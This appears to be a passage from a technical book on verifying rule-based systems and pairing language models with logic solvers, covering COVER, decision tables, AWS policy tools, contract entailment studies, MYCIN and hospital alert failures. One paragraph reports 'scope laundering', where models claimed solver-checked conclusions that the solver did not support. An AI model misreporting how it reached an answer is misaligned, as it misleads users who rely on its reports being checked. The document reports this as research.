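Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems that their developers had already tested and delivered. Preece later summarised the results for four of them in *Building the Right System Right*. The fifth was NEURON, a demonstration system for neurological diagnosis. In this table, size is the number of rules or similar objects.

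| System | Purpose | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU-FDIR | fault diagnosis, NASA | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES | product selection, 3M | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | health care planning | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | fault diagnosis, Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Preece describes these figures as counts of anomalies, but they may include only the anomalies that turned out to be errors. The table lists no deficiencies for DMS1, although Preece and Shinghal describe a harmless missing rule that COVER reported there. The 40 conflicts in DISPLAN also differ greatly from the other figures and should be treated with some caution. Even so, the table shows that ordinary testing had left faults in all four systems.

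The linear and pairwise checks took seconds on each of the five systems. The chain check ran for hours on DMS1 and finished within minutes on most of the others. Its running time depended on how many conditions the rules had and how long the chains were, rather than on the number of rules. Most chains were short, and none of the systems came close to the worst case. Preece and Shinghal therefore doubted that faster algorithms were the most urgent need, though five systems are a small sample for concluding that long chains are rare.

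One of the redundant rules in NASA's system could never fire. It was meant to recognise a particular failure, but it required a control called AAH to be off while the gyro was on, which was impossible. The first condition should have been "AAH on", but nothing in normal use would have drawn attention to the error.

An anomaly is only a symptom, however, and Preece and Shinghal found three kinds that often did not indicate an error:

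- **Subsumed rules in a deliberate order.** In DMS1, one rule for replacing circuit cards applied when four warning lamps were on, and another applied when three of the four were on. The engine tried rules in the order in which they appeared, and the more specific rule came first, so the advice was right. It would have become wrong if somebody had sorted the rules differently.
- **Intended circles.** Some designers used them to represent reasoning that goes round in a loop, and many engines can stop such a loop.
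- **Cases where nothing needs doing.** The missing rule in DMS1 was for a user who had replaced a fuse after finding that it had not blown. Nobody would do that, so the system did not need a rule for it.

The connection checks took little effort and were the most worthwhile, since they found many anomalies, most of which were errors. Amazon's quality report for rules that a language model has extracted from a document covers some of the same faults.

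Preece describes an experiment at the University of Minnesota that compared ordinary testing with a checker simpler than COVER. The researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing at three stages of its development and recorded the share of faults that each method found. Preece and Shinghal did not compare COVER itself with ordinary testing.

| Method | Faults in the specification | Faults in the design | Faults in the implementation |
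|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests that exercise every part of the rule base | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests based on the requirements | 75% | 92% | 62% |

In one experiment the checker did badly, but it could compare rules only in pairs, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with large systems. In another experiment, on two systems for nuclear power, an enhanced version of COVER clearly helped both developers and subject experts find planted faults, while reading the rules by hand was unreliable. The experiments did not measure how many faults the methods would have found together. Preece concludes that very little is known about how well any of these methods work, but the evidence favours using several.

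### Concepts that no rule mentions

All these programs take their conditions from the rules or from a list of declared inputs. If none of the seven cytoxan rules mentions kidney function, the table has no column for it. Every rule could be wrong for patients with damaged kidneys even if the checker reports that all eight combinations have exactly one rule. The penicillin example has the same problem with other medicines. A complete table shows only that the rules cover the distinctions considered by the people who wrote them. To find a missing concept, somebody has to test the rules on real cases or have them reviewed by an expert who did not write them.

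### Decision tables with numbers

Companies now write many of their rules as decision tables in DMN, the business-rules standard. Most such tables contain ranges of numbers, which would make a list of every combination very long. In 2016, Diego Calvanese, Marlon Dumas and colleagues published algorithms that treat each row as a box in a space with one dimension for each input. Two rows overlap if their boxes do, and any space outside all the boxes is a gap. Here is an invented table with two rows:

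| Row | Kidney function | Age | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 60 | 18 or over | half |
| B | 50 or over | 18 to 70 | full |

The program divides the range of kidney function wherever a row begins or ends, in this case at 50 and 60. The same rows apply throughout each strip, so the program only has to compare those rows' age ranges.

| Kidney function | Rows | Ages with two doses | Ages with no dose |
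|---|---|---|---|
| below 50 | A | none | under 18 |
| 50 to 59 | A and B | 18 to 70 | under 18 |
| 60 or over | B | none | under 18 and over 70 |

Two cuts replace thousands of separate combinations of age and kidney function, though the number of regions can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The results also require the same kind of judgement as ONCOCIN's. The overlap is an error under the Unique hit policy, but the Priority policy would resolve it. The author may have left out children on purpose, but the omission of patients over 70 with healthy kidneys is more likely to be an oversight.

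### Showing people what a policy allows

Cloud providers let customers control access to stored files with policies made up of "allow" and "deny" statements. Amazon's policy language combines "deny-overrides" with "forbid unless permitted". Every request therefore has a definite answer, so searching for conflicts and missing rules is of little use. An administrator instead needs to know whether the policy allows what it was meant to allow.

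Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give the example of a musician who wants to publish a few songs. The policy allows everybody to read every file, then denies access to all files except the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. Its effect is to open only those two groups of files, but this is not easy to see from the text. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works it out as follows:

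1. It translates the policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. From the formula it builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts only those requests, and derives a pattern that matches the names of the files they can reach. For the musician's policy, this pattern has more than 4,000 characters.
3. A language model rewrites the pattern in a shorter form.
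4. The program counts the names that each pattern matches and compares the two sets. If they are not similar enough, it shows the user the long pattern instead.

For the sets of names A and B, the similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

so J is 1 if the two patterns match exactly the same names, and 0 if they have none in common. The musician's pattern shrank to one line with a similarity of 1.

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because the language model sometimes gets the pattern badly wrong. Across 546 Amazon policies, the average similarity was 91%, but the short pattern was exactly right for 497 and had almost nothing in common with the correct one for 27. A user who requires a similarity of 1 would see the long pattern, which is accurate but hard to read, for the 49 policies without an exact match. For Amazon, the program compares only names of up to 100 characters, so it would miss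 differences in longer names. The summary also covers only the files, so two policies that give different people access to the same files can have the same summary.

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy by building one formula for the requests that only the old version allows and another for those that only the new version allows. Vatsa and colleagues tested both uses on 41 people, including graduate students and software engineers. In the first task, participants had to find out what a policy allowed when one broad statement was hidden among several restrictive ones. In the second, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. The table gives the number of correct answers.

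| Question | Policy text only | With PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name an allowed path outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| Which paths did the change add? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Which paths did the change remove? | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

On the last and hardest question, accuracy rose from 39% to 93%. Participants answered the questions using the policy text first and then again with the tool, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that a second look alone could have raised the last score to at most about 28 or 29 of 41. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a second look explains the whole improvement on the question about the reports folder, where wrong answers fell from 12 to 6.

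The correct answer to both questions about the change was "none", which the tool showed directly. An ordinary verifier could also have proved the two policies equivalent. The first task is closer to an administrator's usual problem, and there 100% of people could say exactly what the policy allowed with the tool, compared with 61% without it.

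## When a language model translates text for a solver

PolicySummarizer uses its language model last, to shorten a result that other programs have computed. Many recent systems instead use the model first, to translate ordinary text into formulas, and then use a solver to check whether a conclusion follows from them. *CPUNeSy* (2026) traces this design to Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, three systems from 2023. The design is appealing because language models can process almost any text but make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, which solvers handle reliably once the text has been translated into formulas.

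A solver guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the formulas it is given, not that those formulas match the text. Suppose a chart contains the words "no known drug allergies", and the model translates them as "the patient has no penicillin allergy". If the infection is bacterial, the solver can use R1 to prove that the patient should get penicillin. The proof is correct, but the translation dropped the word "known", which left open the possibility of an allergy nobody had asked about. A translation can also be incomplete. If the model skips a sentence about a childhood rash, the solver cannot take the rash into account. A solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket, but it cannot detect a well-formed formula that misstates the text.

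### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this design as its product Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against an organisation's written policy, such as its rules on leave. The service first extracts rules and variables from the policy document, and each variable has an English description. It then translates each question and answer into premises, which describe the case, and claims, which the answer asserts about it. A solver compares the claims with the rules.

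AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains the possible results with examples. The middle column below restates them in terms of entailment.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | the rules and premises entail the claim | leave requires a year's service, and the answer grants it after 18 months |
| INVALID | they entail the claim's negation | the answer grants it after 3 months |
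| SATISFIABLE | they entail neither | leave also requires a form, which the answer does not mention |
| IMPOSSIBLE | the rules and premises contradict each other | a question about employees who work negative hours |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | the translation is too uncertain to check | "Can they take leave?", with no hint of who "they" are |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | some or all of the text matches no variable | a question about cooking pasta |

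A further result, TOO_COMPLEX, means that the input exceeds the service's processing limits.

VALID, INVALID and SATISFIABLE correspond to the answers yes, no and unknown. IMPOSSIBLE has to be a separate result because a contradiction entails every claim and its negation, so every claim would otherwise be both VALID and INVALID.

The INVALID example depends on an unstated assumption. AWS words the policy as "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave". Read as a one-way rule, this doesn't determine whether someone with three months' service gets leave, so the result should be SATISFIABLE. It is INVALID only if the policy also excludes everyone else. Most readers would assume that it does, which is the same step as Clark's completion, but the exclusion must be given to the solver as a formula.

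NO_TRANSLATIONS can appear alongside other results when the service has translated only part of an answer. If a chatbot tells an employee that she qualifies for leave and that her bonus is safe, a check against a leave policy might return VALID for the first claim, while the policy has no variable for the second. An application that looked only for VALID would then show her the claim about her bonus even though it had not been checked.

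### Two variables for one phrase

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a policy with two variables for the same thing, tenureMonths ("How long the employee has worked in months") and monthsOfService ("The employee's months of service"). When an employee mentions "2 years of service", one translation sets tenureMonths to 24 and another sets monthsOfService to 24. The service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, with up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ in practice.

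The choice matters because the solver treats the two names as unrelated. If the leave rule uses only tenureMonths and the translation fills in only monthsOfService, the solver has no value for tenureMonths. A correct claim that the employee qualifies would then be SATISFIABLE instead of VALID. AWS recommends deleting monthsOfService, updating the rules that used it, and giving tenureMonths a longer description that covers phrases such as "length of service" and explains how to convert years into months.

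Without that explanation, a translation may set tenureMonths to 2. If every translation makes this mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and the solver will reason correctly from the wrong length of service.

Each translation has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Customers choose the threshold below which the service reports an ambiguity. A lower threshold produces fewer of these reports but lets more wrong translations through, so AWS recommends changing the threshold only as a last resort.

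### A new employee and two leave rules

Another of AWS's examples has two rules about leave:

- Rule A: IF an employee is full-time THEN the employee is eligible for leave.
- Rule B: IF an employee has at most six months' service THEN the employee is not eligible for leave.

A full-time employee with three months' service satisfies both conditions, so the rules contradict each other and the result is IMPOSSIBLE. AWS suggests merging them into one rule: IF an employee is full-time AND has more than six months' service THEN the employee is eligible. The table shows what happens under different versions of the policy when a chatbot tells this employee, "You are eligible."

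| Rules in the policy | What follows about the employee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A only | eligible | VALID |
| A and B | eligible and not eligible | IMPOSSIBLE |
| merged rule only | neither | SATISFIABLE |
| merged rule and B | not eligible | INVALID |

Suppose the company really refuses leave during the first six months. Only the last version of the policy rejects the false claim. In the first row, the policy lacks the restriction because somebody left out rule B, so the claim passes as VALID even though the translation is right and the proof has no flaw. The merged rule alone removes the contradiction but leaves a gap, because no rule then refuses leave to anybody.

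AWS discusses the missing restriction in a similar example, where parental leave should require 12 months' service. It suggests either adding a rule that refuses leave to newer employees or adding the service condition to the existing rule. The new rule alone would produce IMPOSSIBLE, because the old rule would still grant leave, and the added condition alone would produce SATISFIABLE. Both changes are needed to reject the claim.

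The service's quality report flags conflicts such as the one between rules A and B, but it cannot flag a restriction that nobody wrote down. However, a VALID result lists the rules that support it, so a person who knows the company's policy can notice that rule A has no condition on length of service.

Bayless and colleagues (2025) evaluated this kind of system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. When accuracy matters most, their system translates a text several times and checks whether the formulas are equivalent. They report a soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never judged an invalid claim valid. Amazon's own researchers ran the test. The figure covers only false approvals, so a checker that rarely answered VALID could score just as well while failing to confirm many true claims.

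### Unstated assumptions in contracts

The academic paper *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tests the translate-then-solve design on real contracts. It uses ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 confidentiality agreements, in which each example pairs a passage with a hypothesis about it. The researchers replaced the original labels with strict logical ones, which record whether the passage entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

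One passage lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The hypothesis is neutral because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

The researchers relabelled 400 examples by hand. They moved 71 from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral, and made only 20 other changes. Many conclusions that a lawyer would accept therefore depend on assumptions that are not stated in the contract. The researchers also added reworded hypotheses that needed no such assumptions. This brought the dataset to 610 examples according to the paper's text, but the label totals add up to 500.

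Some of the labels are debatable. For instance, one passage covers information disclosed in any way, but the researchers label the hypothesis "may include verbally conveyed information" neutral. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled their disagreements, which were mostly about whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral.

Wang and colleagues compared four methods on five language models. In the direct method, the model received the annotation guidelines and chose a label. The structured method used a more detailed prompt but still asked for a label directly. In the other two methods, the model first translated the passage and hypothesis into first-order logic. In one, the model then chose the label itself, supposedly by running the solver Z3. In the other, the researchers ran Z3 on code the model had written. The last column shows how often this code was still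 unusable after three repair attempts.

| Model | Direct | Structured | Model reasons from formulas | Z3 | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

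Reasoning from formulas gave the best result for three of the five models, while DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the direct method. Z3's accuracy seems understated for some models because unusable code appears to count as an error. Without those cases, its accuracy would be about 59% for DeepSeek and 64% for GPT-OSS, close to what those two models achieved by reasoning from the formulas.

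The types of error are more informative than the total number of errors. A language model that labels a neutral hypothesis as entailed has usually added an assumption that is not in the contract, while a solver that labels an entailed hypothesis as neutral is usually missing a formula it needed. The figures below are shares of all examples.

| Model | Neutral labelled entailed: direct | Neutral labelled entailed: Z3 | Entailed labelled neutral: direct | Entailed labelled neutral: Z3 |
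|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

With every model, the solver made fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. The sizes of these differences are less certain. Claude's Z3 errors add up to 12% in the full breakdown, but its accuracy implies 25.5%, and the paper's figures for Llama with Z3 are also inconsistent.

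The solver still labelled some neutral hypotheses as entailed because the translations contained assumptions. In one example, the translation of a clause about returning materials included formulas about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract, none of which were in the text. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included an instruction to write down assumptions that usually apply to contracts, while the labels allowed no assumptions.

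Models that reasoned from formulas also misreported how they reached their answers. They often said the formulas entailed or contradicted the hypothesis when Z3, run on the same material, found it neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and report rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding invalid inputs. Such an answer can still match the correct label, but it is a mistake to trust it as solver-checked. The models also missed conclusions that Z3 found, in 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

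Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest model tested and produced the best translations. The other four date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates of unusable code are probably a poor guide to current models. Better models may still not solve the problem of unstated assumptions, because the human annotators disagreed about those too.

### Filling gaps with common sense

When a solver answers "unknown" because a premise is missing, a language model can propose one. This is abduction, with the model supplying the candidate premises. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, built a system called ARGOS that works in rounds:

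1. The solver tries to prove the statement in question or its negation. If it can do neither, it lists every basic statement that the premises already settle as true or false.
2. The language model answers the question five times. In the first round, ARGOS accepts the answer only if all five agree, and it lowers the required share by 0.1 in each later round.
3. If there is still no answer, ARGOS picks one or two statements from the solver's list and asks the model what normally follows from them.
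4. The model scores the resulting rule for common sense and relevance. If both scores are above 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule and returns to the solver.

Cotnareanu and colleagues illustrate this with a children's text about the arctic fox, whose coat turns white in winter. The statement to test is that the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The text does not contain enough information to decide this, so ARGOS adds that a white coat reflects the sun and that whatever reflects the sun does not absorb it. From these premises and one further rule, the solver derives that the statement is false. The second premise is only roughly true, since most surfaces reflect some light and absorb the rest, but a solver treats it as exact.

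The main test used FOLIO, a set of logic problems written in English. Annotators removed some of the links between premises, for example by changing "professor" to "teacher" in part of a problem. With the model Llama 3 8B, a method that only translated the text and ran a solver got 43% right. A majority vote over 20 of the model's own answers got 71%, and ARGOS got 81%. Every answer had to be true or false, so the test gave no credit for recognising that the text left a question open.

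ARGOS also started from translations that the researchers had filtered for errors. With unfiltered translations, its accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO, and from 82% to 73% on QUAIL, a set of reading comprehension questions. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations, none of the premises ARGOS added changed the correct answer, and for 65% of the puzzles it found at least one new statement that the proof needed. But family relations follow strict rules, so a plausible premise is less likely to be false there than in most subjects.

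ARGOS assumes that everyone agrees on what is common sense. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, object that people can hold different but defensible beliefs that lead to opposite answers. For example, if an invitation to a birthday party does not mention gifts, some people would bring one because they think guests always should, and others would not because they think the host would have asked for one. The FOLIO test has a similar problem, because the missing link is that somebody is a professor if and only if they are a teacher, and most schoolteachers are not professors.

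Their system, PACS, therefore asks what most people would conclude. If S is the set of premises, c the statement in question and L(R) the beliefs of a person R, they define the statement's abductive probability as

AP(S, c) = the share of people R for whom S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c

where ⊢ means that c is provable from what stands before it. PACS estimates this share by having a language model generate many lines of reasoning, each of which stands for one person's beliefs. After each step, a solver counts how many combinations of truth values are still possible, and PACS prefers steps that reduce this number quickly. The final answer is the one that most of the completed lines of reasoning support.

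The table compares PACS with ARGOS and with a majority vote over 20 of the model's own answers. Disamb-QA is a test of ambiguous wording.

| Test | Vote, 8B model | ARGOS, 8B | PACS, 8B | Vote, 70B model | ARGOS, 70B | PACS, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 71% | 78% | 82% | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| QUAIL | 70% | 73% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| CosmosQA | 80% | 82% | 82% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
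| Disamb-QA | 81% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 83% | 93% |

PACS clearly helps on FOLIO and QUAIL but hardly at all on CosmosQA, where the questions are simpler and the models made more translation errors. PACS often finds the expected answer, but these results don't show that its samples reflect what people believe, because the samples all come from a single language model and nobody compared them with a survey.

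A majority is also the wrong standard for many decisions. A vote over plausible beliefs, like choosing the most probable explanation, would fill the blank allergy field with "no allergy". In a contract dispute, what most people would assume may be what the parties disagree about. PACS could at least report the estimated share along with the winning answer, so a user could tell a vote of 55% from one of 95%.

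### Comparing several translations

Another response is to treat differences between translations as a sign that the text is unclear. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, do this with VERIMED, a tool for checking the safety requirements of medical devices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement five times, with a setting that makes its output vary. A solver then compares the translations in pairs. If C stands for background facts such as "flow rates are never negative", two translations a and b agree when neither

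C ∧ a ∧ ¬b nor C ∧ b ∧ ¬a

can be true. If one of them can, the solver returns a concrete situation that one translation allows and the other forbids.

Hall and Eiers tested the tool on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. One requirement sets a limit on air in the blood for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and another sets a limit for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The tool flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. After the language model rewrote these using the solver's examples, all the translations agreed. The paper also reports that only 44% of the pairs of translations agreed at first. This cannot be right if the other 52 requirements had no disagreement, since at least 81% of the pairs would then have agreed.

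Agreement after rewriting means that the wording is now clear, but not that it has the intended meaning. The language model chose which limit applies at 200 mL/min, so an engineer still has to confirm that choice. VERIMED therefore shows the rewritten requirement to the user.

The same study contains an error that comparing translations cannot detect. One requirement is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below a limit. Another is that the pressure must always be at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. When both are translated as ordinary formulas, the second makes the alarm's condition impossible, so VERIMED reported the alarm requirement as redundant. But the pressure requirement describes how treatment should go, and the alarm is for when something goes wrong. Deleting the alarm requirement would remove a safety feature. Hall and Eiers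 advise users to review the requirements when they get such a report rather than accept it as final.

They also replaced each requirement in turn with a faulty version. None of the 64 faulty sets contained a contradiction, so a consistency check would have found none of the faults. VERIMED detected 63 of them by comparing each faulty formula with the original, a method that requires the original to be correct.

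In a separate experiment, the language model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given state. The table shows how often the solver accepted its answer after up to five attempts at correction.

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| none | 55.4% |
| the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| which requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| the violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

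Counterexamples are evidently much more useful than general criticism. But the solver checked the answers against the translated requirements, so a wrong answer could pass if the translation was wrong. The formulas also describe only the machine's current state, so they cannot fully express a requirement that the pump stop and remain stopped.

### Ordering translations by strength

When translations disagree, a program can also choose one that errs in the safer direction. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) explain that this direction depends on how the formula is used. A formula that a system enforces should be sufficient for the intended requirement, so that everything it allows satisfies the requirement. A formula that somebody relies on as an assumption should be necessary, so that it assumes no more than the requirement guarantees. A formula that is too strict is therefore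 safe to enforce, although it may reject some acceptable cases.

They illustrate this with the requirement that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A language model offers four readings:

- a certificate and a signed token
- a certificate and an approved network address
- a certificate
- any valid credential

A solver orders the readings by strength. The first two each entail the third, which entails the fourth. Suppose rules require the service to have two independent layers of protection. The program starts with the strictest readings and tries to weaken them. At each step from a stricter formula u to a weaker one v, it asks a language model only about the additional cases, v ∧ ¬u. A request with a certificate alone has only one layer, so the program stops and keeps the first two readings. A second search starts from the weakest reading and establishes that the requirement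 guarantees at least a certificate.

If φ↓ means that at least one of the sufficient readings holds, φ↑ means that all the necessary ones hold, and ctx is the context, the remaining ambiguity is

φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ ctx

In the example, this formula describes services that check certificates but meet neither of the first two readings. This raises a question for the author of the requirement: must the second layer be a token or an approved address, or would something else do?

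Choosing the most common translation can be unsafe. One of AWS's own requirements is that all methods in part of a web service have logging. Of ten translations, four meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and they all have logging". Under the most common reading, a service with no methods would pass, but AWS treats that as a violation. The ordering method chose the stricter reading.

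Acar and Goldweber, who both work at AWS, tested the method on 64 cloud requirements. For 44 of them, all the translations were equivalent. An expert judged the selections for the other 20 after deploying compliant and non-compliant configurations to see what AWS accepts.

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering by strength | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
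| Largest group of equivalent translations | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent translation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Language model judges each translation separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last method used the same model as the ordering method, so the improvement seems to come from asking smaller questions about the difference between two formulas.

A larger test with 152 statements was less favourable. A language model flagged 13 of the selections as suspicious, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three cases, the method had wrongly accepted a weaker formula. In the other ten, none of the available translations was strict enough, but the program returned one anyway because it does not check its strictest candidates. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as cases where the method gave no answer and conclude that at least 149 of the 152 selections were safe. But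 nobody inspected the selections that the model had not flagged, so even by their count, at most 149 were safe. A user of the current program would have received at least 13 formulas that were too weak.

The proof that the method is safe assumes that the language model never wrongly accepts a weakening. In the smaller test, the solver could check 23 of the 30 weakening and strengthening steps that the model had accepted, and 22 of those 23 were right. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the translations, judged the steps and reviewed the selections in the larger test. If it consistently misinterprets a requirement, all its translations may have the same wrong meaning, and neither this method nor VERIMED would detect the error.

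Wang and colleagues propose a method for handling missing premises in contracts. When the solver returns "neutral", a program would look for the smallest set of assumptions that would change that result, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. The researchers have not yet tested whether lawyers find this useful.

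## Harm in use, and logical rules as safety limits

If a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy, who gave this example in 1984, thought the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die long before then. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid. *Common Sense Knowledge* adds that this loss continues while the antibiotic works, and that no notation McCarthy knew of could represent two processes going on at once. Even without such a notation, a single rule about replacing fluids would have let MYCIN give better advice in this case.

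McCarthy replied to his own example that a physician would know the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its users had common sense and understood its limitations. When he asked experts about selling the program to doctors, some would have accepted it if somebody kept its knowledge up to date, while others thought the program was not close to usable because it could not recognise its own limitations.

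MYCIN did very well within its field. In an evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, MYCIN recommended a treatment for each of ten patients with meningitis, as did five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged these recommendations and the treatments the patients had actually received, without knowing which came from a computer. They found MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student.

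The evaluation tested MYCIN's advice only on meningitis, one of the two kinds of infection the program covered. Cholera was just outside that coverage, and the program contained almost no information about it. But MYCIN's vocabulary included the name of the bacterium, so the program accepted the entry and gave an answer.

### Medical alerts that stopped firing

Hospitals now use rules mainly to produce alerts, which appear on a clinician's screen when a patient's record meets certain conditions. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One of the alerts concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland:

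IF the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year AND has had no thyroid test in the past year THEN suggest a thyroid test.

In November 2009, somebody changed the record system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. The rule's first condition was then false for every patient who started the drug after the change. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell only gradually. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear.

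His team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired, and looked for odd patterns. An alert that suggested lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped firing for 850 days. Someone, probably intending to edit a different rule, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking without filling in the values to match. The system treated both conditions as false, so the rule could not fire for any child. The faulty rule resembles the NASA rule that required a control to be off when it could only be on, and a static check might have found it in the same way.

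A third alert suggested an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin, which makes blood less likely to clot, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The system got its list of these drugs from another program. After a server restart, that program began returning an empty list. The alert system therefore found no antiplatelet drugs in any patient's record and treated every patient as not taking one. This is negation as failure, as in R1 with a blank allergy field.

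| Alert | Missing or wrong knowledge | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| thyroid test | no link between the old and new drug codes | over three years | 9,774 alerts too few |
| lead test | two conditions without values | 850 days | 176,708 too few |
| antiplatelet drug | an empty list of drugs | 19 days | 69,592 too many |

The missing code stopped the alert because "takes amiodarone" is a positive condition, whereas the missing list set the alert off because "takes no antiplatelet drug" is a negative one. Clinicians reported the extra alerts almost immediately, but the hospital did not learn of the missing alerts for years.

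The remaining fault was an ordinary programming error during a software upgrade. It produced about 860,000 extra alerts, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram, and many users reported it at once. This example supports the point about detection, but the rules themselves were sound.

Wright and colleagues counted alerts rather than patients. The same alert can appear several times for one patient, and a clinician may order a test without any reminder, so we do not know whether these faults harmed anyone. *Where Does Responsibility Lie* (2022) reports that the effects of such systems are generally positive, but that their use has contributed to serious lapses, some of which harmed patients.

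Other hospitals have the same problem. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright's team, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey cannot measure how common the faults are in general. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar patterns across different organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was that lists of routes included some that do not carry the drug through the body, so a warning meant for tablets could also fire for eye drops.

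### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency opened a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to people claiming benefits. In 2020 a US federal court, the Eastern District of Michigan, described how the system handled suspected fraud without human involvement. MiDAS flagged a discrepancy in a person's records, sent them a questionnaire, used a logic tree (a branching series of tests) to decide whether they had committed fraud, and then started to collect the money.

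The appeals court's ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), gives two ways in which the tree could reach a finding of fraud. One was through certain multiple-choice answers. The other was through no answer at all, which amounts to this rule:

IF the system has flagged a claim AND the claimant has not returned the questionnaire THEN the claimant committed fraud.

A missing reply doesn't show that a claimant committed fraud. She might not reply because the letter went to an old address, or because she had stopped receiving benefits and no longer expected letters from the agency. The four people whose case reached the appeals court had all stopped receiving benefits by the time the agency flagged them. The system treated the absence of an innocent explanation as proof of guilt. If it had treated "this person committed fraud" as false until somebody proved it,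 a missing reply would have cleared the claimant.

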